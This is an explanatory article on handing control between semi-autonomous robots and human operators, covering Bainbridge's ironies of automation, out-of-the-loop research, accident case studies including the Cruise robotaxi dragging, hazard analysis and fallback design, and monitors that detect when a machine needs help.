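# Human operators and semi-autonomous robots: handing over control in exceptional conditions

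## Why automated machines still need operators, and why operators struggle to step in

A semi-autonomous robot performs its task alone under some conditions and depends on a person under others. A delivery robot, for example, follows a mapped route along a city pavement until it reaches a stretch that a road crew dug up that morning. The only way around is through the traffic lane, where its makers never meant it to go, so the robot stops and sends a request and live video to a control room. An operator sees that the crew has coned off a path along the kerb and marks a route through the cones. The robot then continues alone, and the operator turns to other work. Robotaxis, drones, ships with automatic navigation and airliners on autopilot depend on people in broadly the same way, though an airliner cannot stop and wait.

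Engineers call the set of conditions a machine is designed to handle (places, weather, speeds, situations) its operational design domain. The delivery robot's domain includes pavements and crossings but not traffic lanes. An exceptional condition is a situation outside that domain, or one inside it that the machine cannot resolve alone. A handoff is the transfer of control, or of a single decision, between machine and operator in either direction. In the robot's case, the control-room worker took over one decision and then gave the task back. If nobody had answered, the robot would have needed a fallback, which is whatever the system does when neither normal operation nor timely human help is available. A fallback is usually meant to bring the machine to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as standing still at the edge of the pavement with the lights on.

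### What the person is there to do

This arrangement is called supervisory control. *Telesystems*, a set of robotics lecture slides (Murphy, 2019), adapts a definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: one or more people give a computer directives from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring, comparing with a target and correcting. Murphy distinguishes shared control, in which person and robot both contribute at once (typically the person plans and the robot reacts), from traded control, in which they take turns. Handoffs belong to traded control. In July 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle called NavLab travelled 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for 2,797 of them. People drove the other 52 miles, under 2 per cent of the trip, because the vehicle still needed a driver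 for such things as getting on and off the interstate.

The person's job takes three main forms. A continuous supervisor watches the machine all the time and corrects it without waiting for a signal, as airline pilots do with the autopilot engaged. A standby driver may attend to something else but must take control when the machine issues a takeover request. A remote assistant gives advice or information from elsewhere to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, such as telling it that the lorry ahead has broken down and that it should pass on the left. If the remote person steers, brakes or sets the speed directly, the job is called remote driving and is more like a standby driver's, but done over a communication link.

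For road vehicles, these jobs correspond roughly to three of the automation levels defined by SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises it and watches the road throughout. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a paper on drivers' readiness to take over, describes level 3 as the system performing the driving task under specific conditions while the driver stays prepared to intervene on request. Within its operational design domain, a level 4 system also handles its own fallback, so it must reach a minimal risk condition without waiting for a human. A level 4 robotaxi may still contact a remote assistant, usually to get moving again or to choose a way through, but its safety should not depend on the answer. At levels 2 and 3, safety does depend on the driver, so the weaknesses of human operators matter most there.

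### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described those weaknesses before robotaxis existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt with the control rooms of industrial process plants and took some of its examples from aircraft.

She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will automate as many of their tasks as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes cause operating problems that somebody has to deal with. The operator is also left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little equipment to support them. In a highly automated plant, the remaining tasks are to check that the automation works and, when it does not, to take over or fetch someone more experienced.

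Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect abnormal readings, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Traditionally, operators are made to log the readings so that they pay attention, but this does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

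A deeper difficulty with monitoring is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, weighing more variables and deciding faster. No operator can check its decisions in real time, so at best the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the task to begin with, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator should overrule the machine.

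Operators lose the manual skills they need for a takeover when they don't use them, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. When they take over, the output may start to swing, and it is difficult to tell whether the original fault or the operator's actions are the cause. Correcting the swings adds to the operator's workload.

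Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern at the time that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators who now monitored them, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

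Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. In that time they formed predictions and provisional decisions, which are more useful than raw readings and take longer to acquire. An operator called away from another activity by an alarm has had no time to form them, and must act on minimal information if the situation demands immediate action.

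These losses matter most during a takeover, which usually happens because something has gone wrong and is likely to require an unusual remedy. The operator then needs to be more skilled and under less load than average, but automation has reduced operators' skill and added to their load. It has also made the job unattractive, because operators bear heavy responsibility through long stretches of boredom. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

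Automation can also hide a slow fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings near normal until the controller can compensate no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes an airliner accident of this kind. A Boeing 747-SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose sideways, and the autopilot made steadily larger control inputs to hold the course. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots did not understand what was happening. They recovered seconds before they would have hit the sea, after the forces of the dive had pulled the landing gear out and slowed the aircraft. The investigators faulted the captain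 for not monitoring his instruments properly, and suggested that he would probably have avoided the dive by disengaging the autopilot as soon as the engine lost thrust.

Bainbridge still recommended automation for some failures. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended that the plant shut itself down, which would now be called a fallback to a minimal risk condition. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. She thought only an automatic response would work for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process at all. People remain useful when they have several minutes to work out what is happening. They can also help with somewhat faster failures if they have practised the response often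 enough on a realistic simulator to react more quickly.

Bainbridge argued that operators who rarely have to step in need deliberate practice, because they miss the experience of controlling and thinking about the process that frequent alarms would give them in their normal work. They can get this practice through a spell of hands-on control in each shift or on a simulator. Simulators can't be programmed with faults that nobody has foreseen, so training must teach general problem-solving strategies as well as rehearsed responses. Bainbridge found it odd that companies drilled operators in following procedures and then relied on them to supply intelligence in situations the procedures didn't cover. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

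Her argument shows that keeping a person competent costs more per intervention as interventions become rarer. Rarer interventions also put fewer people at risk in total, but whether that justifies spending less on them depends on how bad each failure would be. A company may sensibly spend the money on a better fallback and stop relying on the person, but it should not cut the person's practice while still relying on them.

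### Out of the loop

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from research on plant operators and general findings about memory and attention. In the following decade, Mica Endsley and her colleagues tested part of this argument in experiments on what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) applies the term to anyone removed by automation from direct, real-time control, whether that person supervises a computer, waits for a critical event or only accepts and rejects what the computer does. It lists four consequences: failure to notice changes, too much trust in the automation, decay of manual skill, and loss of situation awareness.

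*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) gives the usual three parts of situation awareness: perceiving the critical elements in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone after a takeover request on a motorway may see cones and brake lights at once, but will take longer to understand that the lane is closing, and longer still to expect the van alongside to move across. Someone who had been driving all along would already expect it.

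In one of the founding experiments, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make decisions as a specialist would. They then made the system fail and measured how long people took to make decisions without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had while working with the system was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris judged that the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, from working out an answer to looking over one the system had produced.

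That explanation has different practical consequences from Bainbridge's point about vigilance. An alarm or a camera pointed at the driver's eyes might be enough if the only problem were wandering attention. But if passive processing is to blame, a person can watch the right display the entire time and still be slow to respond, because watching does not build the same understanding as deciding. The experiment shows that low awareness was associated with delay. The causal explanation is the researchers' best inference, and they stated it cautiously.

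Kaber and Endsley then asked which parts of a task a person needs to keep. Thirty university students played a simulation in which they had to eliminate moving coloured boxes of different sizes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, which differed in whether the human, the computer or both monitored the screen, generated options, selected one and carried it out. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation stopped three times for a minute each, leaving the student in manual control. The experimenters paused the other two at random moments to ask the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

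Students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated strategies jointly, and they overlooked the most boxes under fully manual control. Automation helped these players, so the study does not support a general preference for manual operation, but it mattered which part of the job the computer took. These results come from students playing a game, and the best division of labour may well differ for a vehicle in traffic.

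The word "loop" is also ambiguous. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of phrases such as "human in the loop", points out that Endsley and Kiris were writing mainly about an information loop, whereas many people take the phrase to mean a control loop. A person can be in one without being in the other. A driving instructor with a spare brake pedal is outside the control loop for most of a lesson but well inside the information loop. The reverse case is an operator who has the controls but lacks a usable picture of what the machine is doing.

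Murphy uses the crash of DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft, to show what happens when information and control both reach the operator too late. The satellite link added a seven-second delay. The pilot's interface suited engineers diagnosing a fault afterwards, not real-time flying, and the pilot needed more time to switch from what he had been doing. Murphy thinks even experts could not have taken over in time, and she advises against treating remote manual control as "Plan B" without designing a smooth transfer.

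Remote operators are generally poorly placed to take control. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), on autonomous ships, warns that passive monitoring leaves operators ashore out of the loop and that sensor data may arrive faster than they can absorb it during a handover. Similarly, a remote assistant who answers calls from many vehicles was not following the calling vehicle beforehand and has to work out the scene from scratch.

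In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley summarized the research as what she calls the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators' awareness falls, which makes them less likely to be able to take over manually when needed. This parallels Bainbridge's last irony, which concerns operators' training rather than their awareness.

### What three decades of accidents added

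Strauch, who retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, had taken part in several of the investigations that he compared with Bainbridge's paper. One of them concerned an incident on a cruise ship more than two decades after the 747's dive. The captain and the staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. When the turns reached a limit and set off alarms, the officers raised the limit, which let the rudder swing further. About 17 minutes after first engaging the system, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge.

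Within minutes the turns grew much sharper. The second mate disconnected the automation and steered by hand, as operators learn to do in an unfamiliar situation. His corrections made each swing larger than the last, until the ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. He had not known about the settings, and the navigation system had been steering as they required. Bainbridge had predicted almost this sequence, including the oscillation and the operator's difficulty in telling a system fault from his own misjudgement.

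Calling for a more senior person does not necessarily help. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, hundreds of miles away. For over 17 hours the operators mistook the alarms for signs of a column separation, a break in the flow inside an intact pipe. The remedy for a column separation is more pressure, so they twice ran the pumps, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. They asked their supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons spilled, and the cleanup cost over $1 billion. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge will be no better placed than the operator. Any company that plans to send a robot's hardest cases to an on-call expert faces the same problem.

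Strauch was most struck by errors that recurred in an industry that studies its accidents closely. In 1984 a DC-10 landed in New York 30 knots faster than the speed its pilots had selected and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed from a selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed, killing nine people. In both cases the autothrottle, which controls speed automatically, had malfunctioned and the crew had not noticed. In 2013 a Boeing 777 landing at San Francisco was about 20 knots too slow and struck the edge of the runway, killing three people. This time the autothrottle worked as designed. After the pilots reduced thrust by hand, it switched to a mode that no longer held the speed, and only a small visual cue on the display indicated the change. Neither the pilots nor the airline's instructors knew it could do this.

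Strauch drew two additions to Bainbridge's list from cases like these. First, designers keep adding functions that operators don't need, and training does not keep pace, so people can qualify on a system without understanding parts of it. Second, Bainbridge's simplest remedy, regular hands-on control, often goes unused. The airline that flew the 777 required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

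Air travel in the United States became safer between Bainbridge's paper and Strauch's. The country typically had two or three major air transport accidents a year when Bainbridge wrote, but by the time Strauch wrote, its most recent fatal commercial jet accident was the San Francisco crash four years earlier. Strauch credits better equipment, terrain and collision warnings, improved training and the accident investigations themselves. Accident reports select for takeovers that went wrong, so they can show how handoffs fail, but not how often. Even so, Strauch expected the ironies to persist. Nobody can yet guarantee a system free of anomalies, so regulators and the public will insist on having a person available, and that person will face the difficulties Bainbridge described.

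He was more worried about cars. In the simulator studies he reviewed, drivers using more automation took longer to brake for a sudden hazard. Much of what researchers assume about people overseeing automation is based on pilots and plant operators, who are selected, regularly checked and trained in simulators. But the owner of an automated car may have had no training on the system.

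## Deciding which exceptional conditions go to a human

The plant operators Bainbridge described were left with the tasks their designers could not automate. A design team can do better by deciding, before it builds anything, whether the machine, an operator or the fallback will handle each exceptional condition. It can also narrow the operational design domain so that the machine never meets a given condition, which is often the cheapest option. The team then records each decision as a functional requirement, which states what some part of the system must do and in what circumstances.

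The requirement "The operator will intervene if the robot meets an unexpected obstacle" is nearly useless because it doesn't specify how the operator would find out, how long they would have to respond, what they may do, or what happens if they are busy with another robot.

### Listing the conditions and finding the hazards

A team can start its list of exceptional conditions with those just outside the operational design domain, such as heavier rain, a steeper ramp or a road missing from the map. It can then add the failure of each sensor, motor and communication link. People who work where the machine will operate know of other cases. A hospital porter, for example, may know which corridor fills up with empty beds.

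The next step is to establish what a person would add. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, describes three advantages a person may have. A person may be better at observing or inferring the situation, may be able to do something the machine can't, such as climb stairs, or may do the same thing more skilfully, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. If none of these applies, calling a person only adds delay. A remote operator may also lack an advantage that someone on the spot would have, such as being able to lift a fallen branch.

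The team also needs to know how each response could cause harm. One method for this is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control, which can happen even when no component breaks. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For every command, or control action, they ask whether it could be hazardous in any of four ways:

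- the controller does not provide it when it is needed
- the controller provides it when it is harmful
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, they work out what could lead to each hazardous action, such as a wrong belief about the situation or missing feedback.

A takeover request in a level 3 car can go wrong in several ways. The car may fail to issue one when roadworks have hidden the lane markings. It may issue one when the driver is less able than the car to cope, for instance just before a bend. Zilberstein cites research showing that drivers who do not scan a curve some five to eight seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough. A request may also come too late in an otherwise suitable place, or the car may stop steering before the driver has hold of the wheel.

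An analysis limited to component failures would probably miss the request before the bend, because every component would be working. It would also miss the autothrottle mode that caught out the Boeing 777's pilots at San Francisco. But STPA does not calculate how likely a hazardous action is, and its results depend on how well the analysts have drawn the control structure. Methods specific to shared control are less established. In a doctoral thesis, Monkhouse developed a hazard analysis for control shared between drivers and automation and tried it on several levels of automation, including a highly automated vehicle with engineers from Oxbotica. Monkhouse treats these cases as a proof of concept and calls for further evaluation before car engineers adopt the method.

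### What an assignment to a human must state

A requirement that assigns an exceptional condition to a person must specify what information, time, authority and skill the person will have. The accidents in the previous section show what happens when one of these is missing. The second mate on the cruise ship did not know what settings his seniors had left in the navigation system. DarkStar's pilot lacked time. The pipeline operators in Edmonton had plenty of time and live alarms but could not tell a rupture from a break in the flow.

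The operator's authority is easy to overlook. An operator who sees that a robot is about to block an ambulance bay, but must phone a manager before moving it, cannot do the job the requirement describes. The requirement should also state what the operator may not do, such as switching off obstacle detection to get a robot through a gap.

The time entry has to cover signal transmission, the operator's decision and the machine's response. Until someone tests it, it is an assumption and may be wrong, as Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots were. If the team can't fill in all four entries with something it is prepared to provide, the condition should not go to a human.

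Sometimes either the robots or the operator can do a task, and the choice depends on which would perform better. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues studied three robots that built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. The software used records of how the robots and the operator had performed on each subtask to predict how long each would take, including the time the operator would need to understand the scene. It used these predictions to decide when to ask for help. The robots working alone were consistently faster than an operator controlling all of them remotely, but less reliable. When the robots could ask the operator for help, assembly was almost as fast as under full autonomy, and the operator had less work than under full remote control.

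This is a sensible way to allocate work when a failure only delays the task by a few minutes, but a poor one when a failure could injure someone, because the average completion time can be low even if a rare failure is disastrous.

### How routine automation affects the assignment

An operator's ability to take over also depends on what the machine does the rest of the time. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater when the machine did more of a given stage of the work or took on later stages. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

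The experiments measured different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means performance tended to improve as automation increased. Across the 16 experiments with data on routine performance, the average was +0.51. Nine experiments measured how well people did the main task by hand after the automation broke down, and their average was −0.34. Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation, with an average of −0.29 across 11 experiments, though two found the opposite.

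The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared automation supporting information analysis with automation that also chose or carried out actions. Their average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. This fits the results of Kaber and Endsley's experiment, which favoured leaving the strategy to the person.

These figures measure how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. The researchers treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, which discards information about size. They also chose the six experiments after seeing the overall results, and the figure of −0.90 may come from fewer than six, since some may not have included a breakdown. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex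 workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that cannot be deduced from experiments, so design principles should come from studying complex settings directly.

Their objection weakens the case for inferring an ideal level of automation from the averages. The direction of the result still justifies caution, because it agrees with Bainbridge's argument and with the accidents. A team that lets the machine choose every action in normal service should not expect the operator to choose well when the machine fails. The team can have the operator make some of the decisions in routine work, or it can rely less on the operator and more on the fallback in an emergency.

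### Keeping the machine safe while it waits

Murphy and David Woods of Ohio State University turned the second of these options into a design rule in 2009. In response to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, they proposed three of their own, which Ohio State News reprints. Under the first, people may deploy a robot only if the combined human and robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires a robot to respond to people as their roles warrant. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it provides a "smooth transfer of control" to others when it does so.

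The 747 crew in the previous section took over from the autopilot too late for a smooth transfer, when the aircraft was already going out of control. Murphy and Woods wanted designers to identify in advance the classes of situation that call for a transfer, and to specify the exchange as part of each role. The robot also needs reflexes of its own. They compared a robot without them to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. Even simple behaviours, such as returning home when the radio signal is lost, were not yet standard when they wrote.

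A smooth transfer does not always give the person complete control. Murphy and Woods accepted that when a response has to be very fast, software may prevent a pilot from overriding the protections that keep an aircraft within safe limits. They also held that designers should expect disturbances of some kind, even if they cannot predict the particular one. A list of exceptional conditions therefore needs an entry for conditions that nobody has thought of.

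But "smooth" is hard to test. Zilberstein offers a more exact requirement, based on what can happen when a person is slow to respond. He distinguishes two types of semi-autonomous system. A type I system's plans don't account for what people might do. For example, when the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode and waits for engineers to send a new plan. A type II system includes human actions in its plans. A vacuum cleaner of this type could text its owner to ask to be carried to the next floor, and allow for the wait.

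Zilberstein calls a system's state live if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a dead end if it cannot. A rover waiting with a charged battery is in a live state, but it reaches a dead end if the battery runs down and it cannot recharge. A semi-autonomous system is strong if it is a type II system that always maintains a safe state, given a particular model of how people behave, and weak otherwise. Under this model, human help comes eventually, but it may come late and the person may make mistakes. A strong system must therefore cope with delay and error, for example by waiting in a way that extends the time available, or by overriding a human command that leads to a dead end.

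Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, put the idea into symbols, and Wray (2019), in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, developed it further. Let s be the situation and i the actor in control, so that the full state is the pair x = ⟨s, i⟩. A capability function ψ(s) gives the set of actors able to control the system in situation s. The live states are then

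L = {⟨s, i⟩ : i ∈ ψ(s)}.

A state is live if whoever has control can exercise it. A car driving itself on a mapped motorway is in a live state. If it drives itself onto an unmapped lane that it cannot handle, the state is no longer live, but it would be if a capable human were driving. Zilberstein's wording is slightly different because it refers to reaching the goal. Wray connects the two by assuming that a system that leaves L, the set of live states, can never return and that every goal is in L.

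A policy π specifies, for every state, what to do and who should have control next. Let T(x, π(x), x′) be the probability that following the policy in state x leads to state x′. The policy is strong if, for every starting state x₀ in L and every length ℓ,

every sequence x₀, x₁, …, x_ℓ with T(x_t, π(x_t), x_{t+1}) > 0 at each step has x_t ∈ L for all t from 0 to ℓ.

So no sequence of events that is possible in the model, however unlikely, may take the system out of the live states. The system is strong if it has a strong policy that is also optimal, meaning that it reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost. In practice an engineer can check a policy one step at a time, because if no single step it allows leads from a live state to one that isn't live, no sequence of those steps can either.

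Handoffs are the steps most likely to fail this check. Wray writes ρ(s, j, i′) for the probability that an attempt to give control to actor j leaves actor i′ in control. Suppose a car approaching an unmapped lane asks the driver to take over, and the driver does so 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure). Otherwise, the car enters the lane still driving itself and so leaves L. The system is weak, and would be even if the driver took over 99.9 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 handoffs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

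Wray's remedy is a third "actor", which represents nobody driving while the car waits at the side of the road. If the driver does not respond, the car pulls over before it reaches the lane. A missed request then delays the trip but leaves the system in a live state, provided that the car is safe where it has stopped. Wray and colleagues explicitly assume that the process can always be aborted safely, for example by pulling over. Their route-planning model also assumes that the machine correctly identifies its situation. Neither assumption held in a crash in San Francisco.

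### When pulling over causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi then misclassified the event as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), causing severe injuries, but she survived.

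Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. The mistaken classification then led it to head for the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind the decision to move. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

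Cruise recalled the software in 950 units. The company explained in its filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that a collision detection subsystem determined how the car responded after a crash (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, NHTSA, 2023). In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. NHTSA quoted Cruise's admission that the car might pull over wrongly after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in its path. In its recall notice (NHTSA, 2023), the regulator warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

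Exponent's analysis was part of a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in a safety analysis based on the two documents, notes that Exponent's part is redacted. Cruise had also been less than open earlier. It records that California suspended its driverless permits partly on the ground that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. However, the technical findings are unfavorable to Cruise, which paid for them, and they agree with its recall filing, so the basic sequence of events seems reliable.

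Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but STPA treats it as a control action, so the analysts must ask when it would be harmful. One such case is when somebody may be under the vehicle. The subsystem was designed to choose between moving and staying put, but the choice depended on recognising what kind of collision had occurred, and the machine had the wrong state (s in Wray's notation).

A better rule might require the vehicle to stay still after contact with a person, or with anything it cannot identify, until someone with an adequate view releases it. A remote operator with only a forward camera would not have an adequate view, because they could not see under the vehicle. The operator might need an underbody camera or someone at the scene. The robotaxi had tracked the woman until just before the impact, so it already had at least some of the evidence for suspecting contact with a person.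 How much evidence should be enough is a question of where to set the detection threshold.

Standing still is also risky, since a stopped car may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. After a minor scrape on a fast road with nobody nearby, moving to the shoulder is probably safer, and a car on a railway crossing can't wait for permission to leave. No single manoeuvre works as the fallback everywhere, so the team has to decide which one applies where, and what the machine does when it can't determine which applies. After a possible collision with a person, staying put is the better default in most places, because the machine can still move later but can't undo an injury it caused by moving.

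Fallbacks should also avoid relying on whatever has just failed. A car that has lost track of its position will struggle to find its way to the kerb, and Exponent counted such an error among the causes of the dragging. After stopping, the machine may still need power, lights and a working radio for as long as help could take to arrive.

### An invented example: a hospital delivery robot

Suppose a hospital plans to use robots to carry medicines from the ground-floor pharmacy to wards on the upper floors. One operator in a control room supports all the robots by video. The design team wants to prevent injuries, blocked evacuations, and late or spoiled medicines. The table lists the team's requirements for three exceptional conditions. The example and all its numbers are invented.

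| | Blocked corridor | Fire alarm | Lift stops with the robot inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assigned to** | Machine if another mapped route exists; otherwise operator | Fallback at once; operator for the restart | Fallback at once; then operator and lift engineer |
| **Hazardous actions** | Squeezing past a bed and catching a drip line; waiting in front of a door | Stopping in a fire doorway; entering a lift; driving against people who are leaving | Driving out when the lift is not level with the floor; running down the battery |
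| **Information for the human** | Live front and rear video, measured width of the gap, delivery deadline | Fire officer's all-clear, position of every robot | Lift fault report, battery level, contents and their expiry time |
| **Time for the human** | 2 minutes to answer | No part in the first response; no deadline for the restart | Operator: 10 minutes to call the engineer and reorder the medicine. Engineer: 4 hours to arrive |
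| **Authority** | May choose a route, order a retreat or cancel; may not disable obstacle detection | May restart robots after the all-clear; may not cancel the fallback before it | Operator may replace the delivery; only the engineer may release the robot |
| **Skill** | Judging gaps on video; recognising ward equipment and emergencies | Restart procedure | Operator: reordering procedure. Engineer: moving the robot by hand |
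| **Fallback** | Return to the last wide stretch, park by the wall and ask the ward to collect | Clear any doorway slowly, park in a marked recess and stay there | Stand still, switch to low power and keep the radio on |

In the blocked corridor, the operator can understand the scene better than the robot can. The robot may measure a gap wide enough to pass through, but the operator can see that the people beside the gap are resuscitating a patient and send the robot back. If the operator doesn't answer within two minutes, the robot loses time and a nurse has to walk further, but nobody is harmed. The robot must have a place to retreat to before it enters a narrow corridor, since it may not be able to find one afterwards.

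The operator has no useful role at the start of a fire alarm, because several robots may need to move at once and the operator may have to leave the building. A robot in a fire doorway moves clear before it stops, since stopping there would prevent the door from closing. It moves slowly in the direction in which people are leaving. If people are too close for it to move safely, it stops and releases its brakes so that anyone can push it aside. The team therefore requires a mechanical design that lets one person roll a loaded robot by hand.

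The robot can safely stand still in the stopped lift, but it may have to wait a long time. If it enters with 100 watt-hours left in its battery and uses 40 watts while idle, it will run out of power after two and a half hours. The engineer may take four, so the robot's radio could go dead before anyone arrives. The team can forbid the robot to enter a lift with less than 160 watt-hours left, or cut its consumption in low-power mode to 25 watts. Either change covers exactly four hours, so a prudent team would add a margin.

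The medicine may spoil before the robot's battery runs out. If it has to stay cold and the box keeps it cold for 90 minutes, a delivery that waits for the engineer has reached a dead end in Zilberstein's sense, even though the robot is safe. The operator therefore reorders the medicine from the pharmacy within the first ten minutes, without waiting to find out how long the repair will take.

Exceptional conditions can also coincide. In this hospital, a fire alarm sends every working lift to the ground floor and opens its doors for the fire service. A robot that followed the rule for a stopped lift would stay inside and take up space that firefighters need. The team therefore gives the fire alarm priority. If the doors are fully open and the lift is level with the floor, the robot drives out and parks. Otherwise, it stays where it is and reports its position to the control room and the fire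 panel.

The last entry on the list covers any condition not listed elsewhere. The robot stops, but if it is in a doorway or a lift entrance and its sensors show that nobody is touching it or in its way, it moves clear first. It then calls the operator, who may tell it to stay, retreat or wait for a porter, but may not drive it remotely along an improvised route. Each such call gives the team a condition to add to the list.

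## Recognising when the machine needs help

The hospital robots in the previous example stop and call the operator when they meet a condition that is not on the team's list. This works only if the robot detects that the condition is new. If its floor sensor reads a film of spilt oil as dry vinyl, the robot keeps its normal speed, and the operator has no reason to look at its video. This is a silent failure, one that the robot neither detects nor reports. Even a well-trained operator with a good display cannot help, because they receive no request to step in.

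Silent failures are hard to design out because people define an operational design domain by conditions in the world ("no roadworks", "no standing water"), while the machine has only sensor readings, a map and radio data. It must recognise the roadworks or the water to detect that it has left its domain, and the weakness that makes it drive badly in those conditions may also prevent it from recognising them.

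### Monitors and what they miss

The simplest monitor is a set of rules. The team turns each limit of the domain into a check on a measurable quantity, such as rainfall, map position, radio link strength or the error in the estimated position. If a value goes out of range, the machine requests help or starts its fallback. Engineers can test such rules one by one and explain afterwards why one did or did not fire.

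A rule covers only the conditions that its writers anticipated. It also fails when its input is wrong. A rule against entering roadworks does nothing if the camera software doesn't classify the cones as roadworks. Rules can also miss combinations of conditions, since low sun, a wet road and faded lane markings may each be within limits but together make the camera images unusable. Some rules can use data that doesn't depend on the cameras, such as a road authority's list of planned closures, but that list will not include a crew that starts early or a lane that the police have just closed.

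A second approach uses the machine's own uncertainty. Software that classifies objects usually attaches a probability to each answer, and the machine can alert the operator when the highest probability is too low. The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can also run several models, or one model several times (an ensemble), and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty.

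Uncertainty estimates typically miss confident mistakes, and an ensemble may miss them too if its members all make the same mistake. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a large language model to choose a robot's next step. One method they tested prompted the model 20 times for each choice, with different worked examples in the prompt. In some scenarios the model never chose the right option, so the ensemble gave that option a probability of zero.

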